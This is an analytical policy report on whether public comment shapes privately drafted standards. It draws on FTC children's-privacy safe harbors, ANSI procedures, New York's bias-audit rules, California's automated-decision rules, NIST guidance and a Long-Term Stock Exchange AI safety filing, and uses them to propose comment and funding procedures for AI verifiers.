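People with an interest in the outcome wrote many of the comments. ESRB, an existing programme, commented on a would-be rival in *Aristotle Application for Safe Harbor* (2011). It knew the subject well but could also gain from a competitor's delay. A law student commented on the same application, partly about teachers' lack of training in online safety. A California state privacy office supported i-SAFE, which had helped with the office's child-safety programme. The Toy Association, a trade association for more than 1,000 toy businesses, commented on TRUSTe's proposed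 changes in *Comments to FTC on Updating the TRUSTe Safe Harbor Program* (2017).

The same few advocacy groups appeared repeatedly and account for much of the documented influence. Two groups, with a legal clinic's help, achieved more with one letter about ESRB than most of the mass campaigns did at the EPA. But their influence depends on having the time and money to read every application.

The FTC can also make a comment seem less critical than it was. The two children's groups, CDD and CCFC, commented on TRUSTe's changes in 2017. Public Knowledge (2024), another advocacy group, reports that several children's organisations considered the changes insufficient. Yet the FTC's *Application of TRUSTe for Approval of Modifications* (2017) classified all six comments as supportive or neutral, then cited the lack of opposition as a reason for approval. One of the "neutral" commenters had asked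 the FTC to investigate whether TRUSTe had violated an earlier settlement.

In the FTC's *Application of Privo, Inc., Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule Safe Harbor Program* (2004), all seven comments supported the application, so no such problem arose.

#### Limits of changing the text

Aristotle's programme shows how a better text can fail to produce better practice. Some of the six commenters on its application had worried about how it would monitor its members. Aristotle met the FTC's staff, revised the application and won approval, according to the FTC's *Application of Aristotle International, Inc* (2012). The FTC (2021) later warned that Aristotle might not have monitored its members sufficiently, and removed it from the list of approved programmes. The commenters had identified the right risk, but they had no role in checking what happened after approval.

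Commenters also could not always see how a programme would judge its members. The FTC posted applications online, and its archived *Children's Privacy* page includes CARU's early self-assessment form and website review form, which are the nearest equivalent to an AI verifier's test questions. When CARU later revised its programme, it asked the FTC to keep the new versions of both forms confidential for proprietary reasons.

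An agency may approve small revisions without public comment. In the FTC's *ESRB Application for Approval of Modified COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2005), the agency approved changes about two months after receiving them because they did not "materially alter" the programme. The letter mentions no public comments. Approving changes without comment saves time when they are minor, but outsiders have to trust the agency's judgement about which ones are.

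Public Knowledge argues that the programmes have a financial reason to be lenient, because companies pay their fees and can choose the least demanding one. It also complains that the programmes had no duty to disclose their annual reports, which left outside groups with too little information to suggest improvements. The FTC's 2025 amendments responded to part of this by adding transparency and reporting duties, including a requirement that the programmes publish lists of their members. BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* explains the new duties to companies.

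### Standards under ANSI rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits private organisations to write standards rather than writing them itself. It calls the results "American National Standards" if the organisations have followed its procedures. No government agency has to approve the text. If an agency later incorporates it into a rule, the public gets a separate chance to comment on that decision.

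ANSI announces each draft in a weekly bulletin. The public has 30 days to comment if the bulletin prints the whole text, 45 if readers can get it electronically, and 60 otherwise. The committee must consider each written objection, try to resolve it, and give the objector its decision and reasons in writing. Committee members must see any unresolved objection and have a chance to change their votes. The objector can then appeal, first to the organisation and later to ANSI.

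This duty to respond comes from a private accreditation contract rather than a statute. An engineer could object that the 20 test runs in the earlier example are too few, and the committee would have to explain why it disagreed. But ANSI's appeal bodies examine whether the committee followed the procedures, not how many runs a good test needs.

The committee's vote gives some further protection. At least two-thirds of those voting must approve a standard, and for safety standards no interest category should normally hold more than a third of the seats. If a committee has 30 members, ten of them from manufacturers, and everyone votes, the manufacturers can neither pass a standard alone, which takes 20 votes, nor block one alone, which takes 11. However, consultants or test laboratories in another category may depend on the manufacturers for income. Determined companies can also get around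 rules on participation, as the steel makers did when they packed the vote on plastic tubing.

Many draft standards are free, but some organisations charge for a copy, and readers may need to buy other standards that a draft cites in order to understand it. A price of $50 would hardly matter to a manufacturer, but it might deter a member of the public, who would have to pay before knowing whether the draft contained anything worth objecting to.

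Researchers also find it hard to measure the effect of comments, because many committees do not publish the comments or their replies. The National Fire Protection Association is an exception and posts both.

### Whether private standards are weaker

A private standard may be strict even if outsiders have little influence on it. In *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), the political scientist Ross Cheit tested the common assumption that private drafters settle for weak rules. He compared public and private standards for grain elevators, aviation fire safety, wood stoves and unvented gas heaters, and found that the private ones were not always weaker.

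The private testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories had a standard for wood stoves that included safety tests, such as whether a stove made nearby walls dangerously hot, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission required only that manufacturers provide safety information. The government was stricter about grain elevators, where dust can explode. Its 1987 rule required employers to clear dust from the riskiest areas once it was more than an eighth of an inch deep, while the private standard was vaguer about cleaning.

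Cheit also found that private bodies tended to act earlier and keep revising their standards, while agencies were more likely to act after an accident and then leave the rule unchanged. This is encouraging for AI verification because tests will need frequent revision.

Four comparisons are too few to show that private standards are generally as good as public ones. Cheit also studied products with a long record of accidents. Engineers knew how stoves started fires, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. Manufacturers and laboratories also had reasons to be careful that had little to do with public comment, including lawsuits and pressure from insurers. The FRONTIER Act would remove much of that pressure by making verifiers immune from most claims over a catastrophe.

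### How closely these cases resemble AI verification

The table applies the four tests of real input to each case.

| Case | Access | Participation | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB and IASB | Good: drafts and letters are free online | Open, but preparers and accountants write more than investors | The boards explain their main decisions, under their own procedures | Some documented changes, often after companies object |
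| Medicare's approval of accreditors | Partial: the notice need not contain the standards | 56 comments in 2013, and at most 11 commenters in 2025 | CMS answered the 2025 comments, often with the same text | CMS credited no changes to comments in 2025 |
| Children's privacy safe harbors | Good for guidelines, weaker for assessment forms | 2 to 14 comments per round | The FTC replies in its decision letter, sometimes briefly | Strong: objections led to changes or rejection |
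| ANSI standards | Mixed: some drafts cost money | Open, but mainly useful to people who follow the trade | Each objector gets written reasons and can appeal | Possible, but hard to measure |

The two cases that involve government approval are the closest to AI verification. In both, a private body writes a standard, competes for paying clients, and needs an agency's permission to operate. They are also evidence that an agency can take comments on one applicant's standards without long delays, since the FTC has to decide within 180 days and CMS within 210. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor California's SB 813 expressly requires public comment on a verifier's methods, but the small number of comments suggests that requiring it would not overwhelm an official.

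The most important difference is that children's privacy groups could compare a private draft with a detailed public rule. If the draft said "online contact information" where the rule said "personal information", they could easily show the error. The FRONTIER Act would require precautions that make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A commenter who thought 20 test runs were too few could not point to a federal requirement for 100. The official could accept either number as consistent with the law, unless the licensing rules had already set a minimum.

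The accounting boards are a weaker comparison because they are more independent than a verifier would be. Since 2002, federal law has funded the FASB through compulsory fees on listed companies, so a company that dislikes a standard cannot stop paying or move to a rival board. A developer could stop paying a verifier or move to another one. The boards can also afford staff to summarise comment letters and write out the boards' reasons, which a small verifier might struggle to fund.

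Hospital accreditors tell hospitals what they will inspect but arrive without warning, which is a precedent for publishing an AI standard while keeping the test questions secret. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital that fixes its fire doors to prepare becomes safer, while a developer that trains a model on leaked questions may only improve its test score.

Revisions would be harder to handle because a verifier may need to change its tests whenever a new model appears. By comparison, CMS reviews an accreditor at least every six years, and the accounting boards often spend years on one standard. If officials treated each change as too small for comment, as the FTC did with ESRB's in 2005, a verifier could cut a test the public had seen from 100 runs to 20 without showing the public the new version.

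## Comment rounds on AI rules and standards

Public comment has changed AI rules in New York and California, and federal guidance on AI risk, sometimes in ways that critics of industry wanted. But New York's most important restriction was already in its first draft, and California narrowed its rules after both political pressure and public comments. The closest test of public comment on a privately drafted AI standard began only in December 2026, at the Long-Term Stock Exchange.

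### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, bars employers from using certain software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. This resembles the verifier model because companies pay private auditors to do the checking.

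The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

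The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules. It published drafts in September and December 2022 and held a hearing on each, according to DCWP (2023). Dozens of organisations and individuals commented on the first draft, Workforce Bulletin reported. DCWP's web page for the second draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, shows 19 online comments, and other people emailed letters.

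| Part of the rule | September 2022 draft | December 2022 draft | Final rule, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Only software whose output carries decisive weight | A more "focused" definition | A somewhat wider definition of AI |
| Independent auditor | Someone not involved in using or developing the software | Also no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | As in December |
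| Software that gives scores | Compare groups' average scores | Compare the share of each group above the median score | As in December |
| Very small groups | Include them | Include them | The auditor may leave out groups that make up under 2% of the data |

#### Did business comments narrow the rule?

Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights nonprofit, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that a potential landmark law had been "watered down". The drafts support her complaint, but they are poor evidence that business comments were the main reason the law was weakened.

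The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The September draft limited this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule or modify a conclusion from other evidence. The law firm Proskauer observed at the time that the draft's definitions narrowed some of the law's wording. An article from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, welcomed the draft's "much-needed clarity".

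An employer that gives a software score 34% of the weight, an interview 33% and a work sample 33% needs an audit because the score counts most. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, it no longer needs the audit, as long as the score cannot override the other evidence.

This limit appeared before the formal comment period opened. Companies may have asked for it in private, or a department with few inspectors may have wanted a rule it could enforce. The council also did some of the narrowing. The original bill would have banned the sale of unaudited software, but the final law regulated only its use.

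Each side gained something after the first round of comments. Epstein Becker & Green's *New Proposed Rules for NYC's Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022) lists the changes DCWP announced in December, including a new definition of the covered software "to ensure it is focused" and a ban on auditors with a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The final rule also no longer covers software that only modifies a human conclusion. Business groups had wanted a narrower scope, so their comments may have contributed to the changes in scope.

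The ban on conflicted auditors is harder to attribute to business. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Workday, called independent audits "not feasible" because the auditing field was new. The law required an independent auditor, so DCWP could not have dropped the requirement. But it could have kept its looser first definition. CDT had warned in October 2022 that the initial draft would weaken the law further, and proposed changes (CDT, 2023).

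The second round led to smaller changes, which Epstein Becker & Green called "modest amendments". One of them, listed by National Law Review among the key changes, widened the rule's scope. The December draft had covered an AI technique only if its developer refined it in particular ways, such as by testing it on separate data, and the final rule removed that condition. If business comments had controlled the outcome, the rule should have become narrower at this stage.

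#### A technical objection that failed

Much hiring software scores applicants instead of giving a yes or no. The city's first draft compared groups' average scores, and the second compared the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. A paper called *Local Law 144* (2023) argued that the city's measures for such scores underestimate bias.

For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the software looks fair. But the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, of whom 18 are men. That means 18% of the men and 2% of the women get interviews, a ratio of about 0.11.

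DCWP kept the median measure. The paper appeared in February 2023, after the second comment period had closed, so it probably came too late to have much effect. The first draft's averages could also be misleading. If every woman scores 50, while half of the men score zero and half score 100, both groups average 50, but an employer that interviews only people who score above 90 will interview no women.

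#### What happened after adoption

Few employers published audits. *Auditing Work*, by Lara Groves and colleagues, counted 19 in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires.

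Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not influence their decisions enough for the law to apply. The definition in the first draft therefore probably affected compliance more than anything DCWP changed later.

Weak enforcement also contributed. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

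After two rounds of comment, the city still left many of the hardest technical choices to private auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor could test a score on its own and find no bias, even if managers used it mainly to reject older women from one neighbourhood.

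One online commenter had asked the city to regulate the auditors. DCWP tightened the requirements for their independence but did not set up a licensing system. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) later reviewed audits under the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* and identified problems with the metrics, the reliability of the data and the groups included. They work for Eticas, an audit company that sells software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in better-specified audits. But their findings fit the earlier criticism of the city's measures.

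### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules give people rights over automated decisions on matters such as jobs and housing. They narrowed much more sharply than New York's between the formal draft and the final text. The agency's board voted four to one in November 2024 to begin the rulemaking, took comments until 19 February 2025 and released a revised draft in May. It adopted the rules unanimously in July. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have another year to comply with the duties on automated decisions.

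The first draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, including software whose output is a key factor in it. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For example, the first draft would have covered software that scores prospective tenants for a landlord if an employee relies heavily on the scores. The final rules don't cover that software if the employee understands the score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

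The board also dropped a right to opt out of profiling for behavioural advertising, which uses a person's activity to choose the advertisements they see. It removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the agency's staff expected the changes to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million. About 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

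#### Comments or political pressure?

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked for narrower rules and attacked the agency's cost estimates. Unions, privacy organisations and consumer groups asked the board to keep or strengthen the draft. The final text moved towards the business position on most of the main disputes.

Politicians were pressing for the same changes. In February, a group of state legislators wrote to the agency that it was exceeding its authority. On 23 April, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to warn about the cost to California's technology industry. A governor's letter carries a kind of weight that a consumer group's comment does not, because the governor appoints two of the five board members, including the chair. Other state officials appoint the other three.

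The dates help a little to separate the two influences. The board discussed ways to narrow the rules at a meeting on 4 April, after the comment period had closed and almost three weeks before Newsom's letter. His letter therefore cannot be why the board started to consider narrowing the rules, though it may have discouraged members from changing their minds. The legislators' letter is harder to separate from the comments because it arrived during the comment period and made similar arguments.

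A third explanation is that some of the opposition came from inside the agency. Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who voted against the first draft, had helped write the state's privacy law and thought the draft went too far. Business comments gave members like Mactaggart arguments and cost figures to use against the draft. If so, the comments mattered mainly because somebody on the board already agreed with them.

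California law required the agency to answer each objection, and the agency published its answers with the final rules. Consumer groups could read why they had lost, but the answers were of limited practical use to them because the board had substantial discretion over the policy and a court would be unlikely to make it restore the wider definition.

The same package requires some businesses to have cybersecurity audits. California's first draft required internal auditors to report to the company's board, but the final rules allow them to report to an executive who is not directly responsible for cybersecurity. This change relaxed the independence requirement for those auditors, whereas New York strengthened its auditors' independence between drafts.

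### The White House AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, a list of federal policies for keeping the United States ahead in AI. It received 10,068 comments by the March deadline and published the plan in July. People commented on a list of broad topics, such as energy, cybersecurity and open-source models, without seeing a draft. Because the request was not a proposed rule, the government had no duty to answer the comments.

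The comments came from AI companies, trade associations, universities and many individuals, including artists and writers who objected to companies training AI on their work. Companies generally asked for more specific government action. The table compares some of the main requests with the plan.

| Issue | What commenters asked for | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google wanted freedom to train on copyrighted work, and artists wanted protection from it | Did not address it |
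| State AI laws | OpenAI wanted federal protection from them | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Power and data centres | Several developers wanted faster construction | Proposed faster permits |
| National security testing | Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test powerful models | Gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a role in evaluating them |

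The plan therefore matched several, but not all, of the large companies' requests. It included neither protection for artists nor the legal permission AI companies wanted. If the plan had reflected the number of letters on each topic, it would have said much more about copyright.

These matches are weak evidence of influence because there was no earlier draft to compare with the plan. President Trump had ordered officials in January to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI, so the administration would probably have supported faster construction even if no company had written. Companies could also talk to officials privately, and they had reason to repeat the same requests in their public letters.

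A better test would look for an unusual proposal that appears in one comment, has no earlier history in government and is then included in the plan. Even that would be uncertain, since two people can have the same idea. In New York, by contrast, anyone can see that the definition of an auditor changed between September and December, which at least narrows down when the drafter decided to change it.

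### NIST's drafts and requests for comment

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, invites comments on technical AI guidance before a standards committee has adopted anything. In 2025 it began piloting "zero drafts". NIST gathers ideas, writes a preliminary text and takes public input, then offers the text to a private standards body as a starting point. The first topics were documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems.

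Inviting comment on an outline addresses the complaint that comment usually comes too late. An engineer could suggest a better way to test long conversations before the standard is drafted. But the standards body can then rewrite the text under its own procedures, so the engineer might have to win the same argument twice. A large company can take part in both stages more easily than a university researcher can.

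#### A business group asks for more testing

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, commented on NIST's testing outline in September 2025. The Chamber's comment, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), made eight requests. One was to treat adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, as a central part of evaluation instead of an optional appendix. Others were to monitor AI systems after release, to say more about systems that act without human oversight, and to check where a model came from.

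The Chamber's letter is not what one would expect if firms used comments to weaken standards. One explanation is that NIST's standard would be voluntary, as the Chamber emphasises. A company can support thorough guidance if it remains free to ignore the expensive parts. Many of the Chamber's members also buy AI systems, and buyers benefit when sellers test their products properly.

All eight requests are for NIST to add or clarify material, and none proposes a number or a pass mark. Firms might disagree much more over a sentence requiring 100 test runs than over a general statement that testing is important. The letter shows that businesses do not always use comments to seek weaker rules, but it does not show how they would respond to a compulsory standard.

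#### Guidance that changed

NIST's guidelines on misuse of AI models provide better evidence that comments can affect technical guidance. In July 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute published a draft on how developers should manage the risk of someone using a model to cause serious harm. More than 70 people and organisations commented on it. A second draft in January 2025 gave more detail on evaluating models and added separate guidance on cyber and biological risks.

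The second draft also put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the extra danger a model creates beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had argued for this approach. If a model helps someone find a dangerous recipe that is already on the first page of an internet search, the marginal risk is low, even though the absolute danger may be high. The draft also included more on how developers of open models could apply the guidelines.

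NIST linked the revision to the comments, so the guidelines pass the effect test more convincingly than the White House plan. Among the changes, more detailed evaluation could add to developers' work, while the marginal-risk approach could reduce it. Because the guidance was voluntary, NIST made these changes without the threat of a lawsuit over an unanswered comment. This is encouraging for a verifier that invites comments by choice, although NIST had public funding and did not depend on developers' fees.

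The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has continued to ask for input. In January 2026 it requested information on the security of AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running programs. That month NIST also released a draft guide on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests, which involves some of the same choices a verifier would make.

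NIST asked for comments about agents before it had written a draft, so people could raise a danger it had not considered but had no text to criticise. When it invited comments on the benchmark guide, readers could object to a particular sentence, but NIST had already chosen the structure and most of the topics. An organisation with time for only one comment would do better to answer the early request if it thinks officials misunderstand the problem, and to comment on the draft if it has found a technical mistake.

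### The Long-Term Stock Exchange's AI safety standards

The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) announced on 1 December 2026 that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require annual independent examinations and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Entrepreneur Eric Ries founded the exchange to encourage companies to plan for the long term, according to LTSE's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Board Names Maliz Beams Interim CEO* (2026).

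The Long-Term Stock Exchange's listing standards are the closest of the five cases to a privately drafted verifier standard with a public comment stage. Like other exchange rules, they go out for comment before the SEC decides on them, but they can bind only companies that choose to list on the exchange. Its first listings, in 2021, were the software companies Asana and Twilio, which also kept their listings on the New York Stock Exchange.

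#### The comment window

LTSE filed its rule on long-term policies on 25 June 2019, and the SEC published it on 12 July with a comment deadline of 2 August, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019). The SEC approved the rule on 21 August. If the exchange filed its AI standards on the day it announced them and the SEC followed the same timetable, the three-week comment period would run from 18 December to 8 January, over Christmas and New Year, and approval would come on 27 January.

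The SEC normally has 45 days after publication to approve a proposal, reject it or begin proceedings to examine it further, and can extend this deadline to 90 days. If it begins proceedings, the decision can take up to 240 days from publication. In 2024 the SEC extended its initial deadline for LTSE's new trading platform.

As of 5 December, four days after the announcement, it is too early to know who will comment or whether the exchange will respond. Judging by its earlier proposals, the exchange may hear from very few people.

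| Year | Proposal | Comment letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "LTSE Listings", an optional category on another exchange, IEX | 23 |
| 2019 | Registration of LTSE as an exchange | 1 |
| 2019 | Long-term policies for listed companies | 1 |
| 2021 | Enforcement of those policies | 0 |
| 2024 | New trading platform | 0 |

The 2018 proposal attracted the most interest. IEX replied to the commenters and later amended its proposal. But the SEC invited comments on the amendment in the same notice that approved it, so anyone who disliked the new text could object only after the decision.

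The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change To Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) records only one letter on long-term policies, from the Council of Institutional Investors, which supported the rule. AI safety will probably attract more attention, partly because investors may want to know whether a company's AI could cause an expensive accident.

#### What commenters could ask

The 2019 rule requires companies to publish five policies, on their stakeholders, strategy, pay, board and investors, but gives them considerable freedom over the contents. The exchange told the SEC that it would check whether a company had addressed every required element in a way consistent with a set of broad principles. If the AI standards work the same way, an examiner might confirm that a company has a policy on dangerous AI behaviour without testing whether its systems behave dangerously.

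Commenters could therefore ask what the examiner must do and who counts as independent. The second question looks especially promising because New York's DCWP tightened its definition of independence after the first comment round. For instance, a commenter could ask the exchange to bar examiners from selling consulting services to the companies they examine, which the exchange could do without redesigning the standards.

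Enforcement deserves as much attention as the examination. Under a process the SEC approved in 2021, a company that violates the Long-Term Stock Exchange's rule on long-term policies has 45 days to submit a plan to correct the problem. The exchange can then give it up to 180 days to comply, though the company must announce the violation promptly. Nobody commented on this process, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change to Amend LTSE Rule 14.501* (2021). Six months may be reasonable for rewriting a policy on executive pay, but it would be a long time to leave a dangerous AI system without safeguards.

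LTSE has mixed incentives. Its *Listing Standards* presents the exchange's principles as what sets it apart from other exchanges, so a weak AI standard could damage its reputation. But LTSE also needs companies to list, and in 2019 it told the SEC that any company unwilling to meet its standards could list on another exchange.

#### A legal objection to the standards

Opponents may argue that AI safety has too little to do with the purposes of securities law. In December 2024 a federal appeals court voted nine to eight to strike down the SEC's approval of a Nasdaq rule that required most listed companies to disclose information about their directors and explain a lack of diversity on their boards. The court held that the SEC had not shown how the rule was related to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act.

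LTSE can reasonably reply that an AI failure can cost shareholders money and that a misleading safety statement can deceive them. Letters supporting the standards would therefore be more useful if they explained how examinations protect investors. A letter that discusses only the danger to humanity, even if it is right, would give the SEC little help in defending its approval.

This could also distort the standards. Suppose one AI failure would cost a company $50 million and another would injure many strangers but expose the company to little legal liability. An investor-protection rule would give more weight to the first. Commenters could ask the exchange to cover both, but the SEC might still approve a standard that covered only the first.

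### What so few cases can support

Three of these rounds, on New York's hiring rules, California's automated-decision rules and NIST's misuse guidelines, produced both a draft and a later text, and the text changed after comment each time. Three cases are too few to establish that most AI drafts change. If only 37% of all drafts changed after comment, a random sample of three would still have about a 5% chance of including only drafts that changed (0.37³). These three are also not a random sample, since controversial rules attract both comments and researchers.

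A few cases can still disprove claims that something always or never happens. New York tightened its definition of an independent auditor despite business doubts about the audits, so business does not win every dispute over AI rules. NIST revised voluntary guidance after comments, so revision does not always require a threat of litigation. The California case is less useful for testing either claim, because comments and political pressure favored the same outcome.

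None of the three comment rounds had a private drafter that depended on fees from the companies its standard would cover. The LTSE filing could be the first such case. The clearest evidence of influence would be a letter that asked for a particular change, such as the ban on consulting by examiners, followed by an amendment that made the change and credited the letter. If nobody comments, the round will show little about how a private drafter handles criticism.

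## Procedures that could give outside comments more weight

Outside comments seem to carry the most weight when somebody pays skilled people to write them and the decision-maker must respond to them. American utility regulation has both features, and a large study of it links consumer advocates to lower allowed profits. There is less evidence for other remedies, such as early outreach and citizen panels. None of the AI laws and bills described so far clearly applies any of these remedies to a verifier's own tests.

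### A duty to reply

No court makes private verifiers answer comments, but a licensing agency could require replies as a condition of the licence. The verifier would publish its draft, take comments for perhaps 30 days, and publicly answer every significant objection with reasons. A commenter whose objection went unanswered could appeal to the agency, which could send the standard back.

ANSI's appeals check only procedure, but the official hearing an appeal over an AI test would have to decide whether the verifier's answer dealt with the objection. Otherwise a verifier could send every critic the same paragraph, much as CMS did with critics of hospital standards. The official would need some technical staff but would not have to choose the best test. If an engineer objected that unlimited retakes let unsafe models pass, the official would only have to decide whether the verifier had given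 a sensible reason for allowing unlimited retakes.

Answering the comments should be manageable. The busiest children's privacy round with a known total drew 14 comments. If each comment raised five points and each point took three hours to answer, the replies would take 210 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. A page limit on comments would stop a developer from overwhelming a small verifier with long submissions that it has to answer.

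California came closer to this in January 2026, when a version of SB 813 included a public registry of verifiers' standards and a duty to facilitate comment, according to a state Senate analysis. The final law has neither. The Government Operations Agency could still try to add a duty to reply to comments to its criteria for designating verifiers. In Ohio, the text of a pending bill would require applicants to file a plan with the attorney general, along with any other material the attorney general's rules specify. Those rules could require a record of comments and replies.

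### Paying for expert comments

A duty to reply is of little use if nobody can afford to find the faults in a draft. Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026) report in *Powering Participation* that thirteen states have programmes that pay outside groups to take part in cases before the commissions that regulate electricity and other utilities. Much like parties to a lawsuit, these groups, called intervenors, hire lawyers and expert witnesses, and the commission treats their testimony as evidence. Customers usually bear the cost through their bills.

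The Environmental Defense Fund, which published the report with a partner organisation, has a financial interest in the subject. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025), a list of claims pending before California's utility commission, includes a $37,883 claim from the group. But the report openly discusses the programmes' faults.

| State | When groups get paid | Limit | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
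| California | After the decision, if they made a "substantial contribution" | None | A few experienced groups do most of the work |
| Michigan | Up to 85% as costs arise, the rest after a final report | $2.1 million a year | Five groups won grants in 2024 |
| Connecticut | After the decision, or earlier in cases of hardship | $1.2 million a year, and $100,000 per group per case | Five groups applied in the first round |
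| Idaho | After the decision | $40,000 per case, shared | Groups trim their claims to fit |
| Maine | As costs arise, from a grant agreed in advance | None | One group had applied by May 2026 |

#### What the money buys

California's utilities commission awarded $25.5 million on 337 claims from 2008 to 2012, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013). That is about $76,000 per claim. In one case, an intervenor raised more than 60 issues about a utility's rates and received $784,000. The commission estimated the benefit to customers at $354 million.

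Michigan publishes similar estimates. It closed out about $821,000 in grants during 2024. The savings listed beside them total about $598 million, but several cases appear twice because two grants paid for work on them. Counting each case once lowers the total to about $454 million.

Even the lower figure is probably too high. Michigan's attorney general also argues for consumers, with about $1.9 million a year from the same fund, and may be responsible for some of the savings. A utility that expects a cut can also ask for more than it needs, just as an agency can pad a draft rule. When DTE Electric asked to raise residential rates by 13.9% and got 6.38%, it may never have expected to get the full increase. But even if the estimate were 50 times too high, the savings would still exceed the state's annual grant budget.

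The benefit of a better AI test would be much harder to estimate in dollars than savings on an electricity bill, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a longer test prevented.

#### Slow payment and familiar faces

California pays too late for many small groups. State law gives the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) 75 days to decide a claim for intervenor compensation, but it met that deadline for only 6% of the claims the state auditor reviewed. The commission later said that meeting the deadline depended mainly on having enough staff, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses*. In June 2026, CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) still included claims from December 2024.

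One frequent intervenor told Westbrook and colleagues that payment arrives, on average, about 30 months after a case opens. Some groups borrow at 9–10% interest to cover the gap. Borrowing $100,000 for 30 months at 10% simple interest would cost $25,000.

Partly for this reason, the money goes to few recipients. Ten groups received 84% of the California awards that the auditor examined. A separate programme for insurance cases is even more concentrated. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, received about $1.43 million in 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says*, 2026), which was 97% of the total (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). The state's insurance commissioner has proposed changes to bring in a wider range of participants.

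Whether this concentration is a failure depends on what the programme is for. A few experienced groups may be what a technical standard needs, and two of them won all eight changes they sought in the ESRB privacy guidelines. But such groups may not know what a crisis-line volunteer knows. One person interviewed for *Powering Participation* said customers close to losing their electricity often go unrepresented even where funding exists.

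Paying earlier helps but is not enough by itself. Nobody applied in Maine while the state paid only at the end of a case, and it had only one applicant after it began paying earlier. New groups also need to hear about the programme and find a lawyer who knows the procedure.

For AI standards, Michigan's approach looks better than California's, because a verifier might revise a test several times in the 30 months that a California group waits for its money. Suppose a fund paid up to $100,000, Connecticut's limit per group, for expert comments on each revision. If five verifiers each made four revisions a year, the fund would spend at most $2 million a year, slightly less than Michigan spends on grants.

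### Standing consumer advocates

Another approach is to set up a permanent public office with its own staff. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created consumer advocates who can take part in utility cases and appeal the decisions. In 2009, the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) provides the best evidence, drawn from 1,349 reviews of electricity rates from 1980 to 2007. In states with a consumer advocate's office, commissions allowed utilities a return on shareholders' money 0.45 percentage points lower on average. For a typical utility, this would reduce operating income by about $7.9 million, or 3.7%. States that create these offices may favour consumers anyway, so the researchers used changes over time and other statistical methods to separate the office's effect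 from the state's politics. These methods are imperfect, but they provide much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of states.

Fremeth and colleagues attribute the effect to two legal rules. The advocate has a right to see everything the utility files, and the commission must be able to justify its decision from the evidence or risk losing in court. In 2006 the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission did not adopt the expert's figure, but it commented on the value of the approach and allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended.

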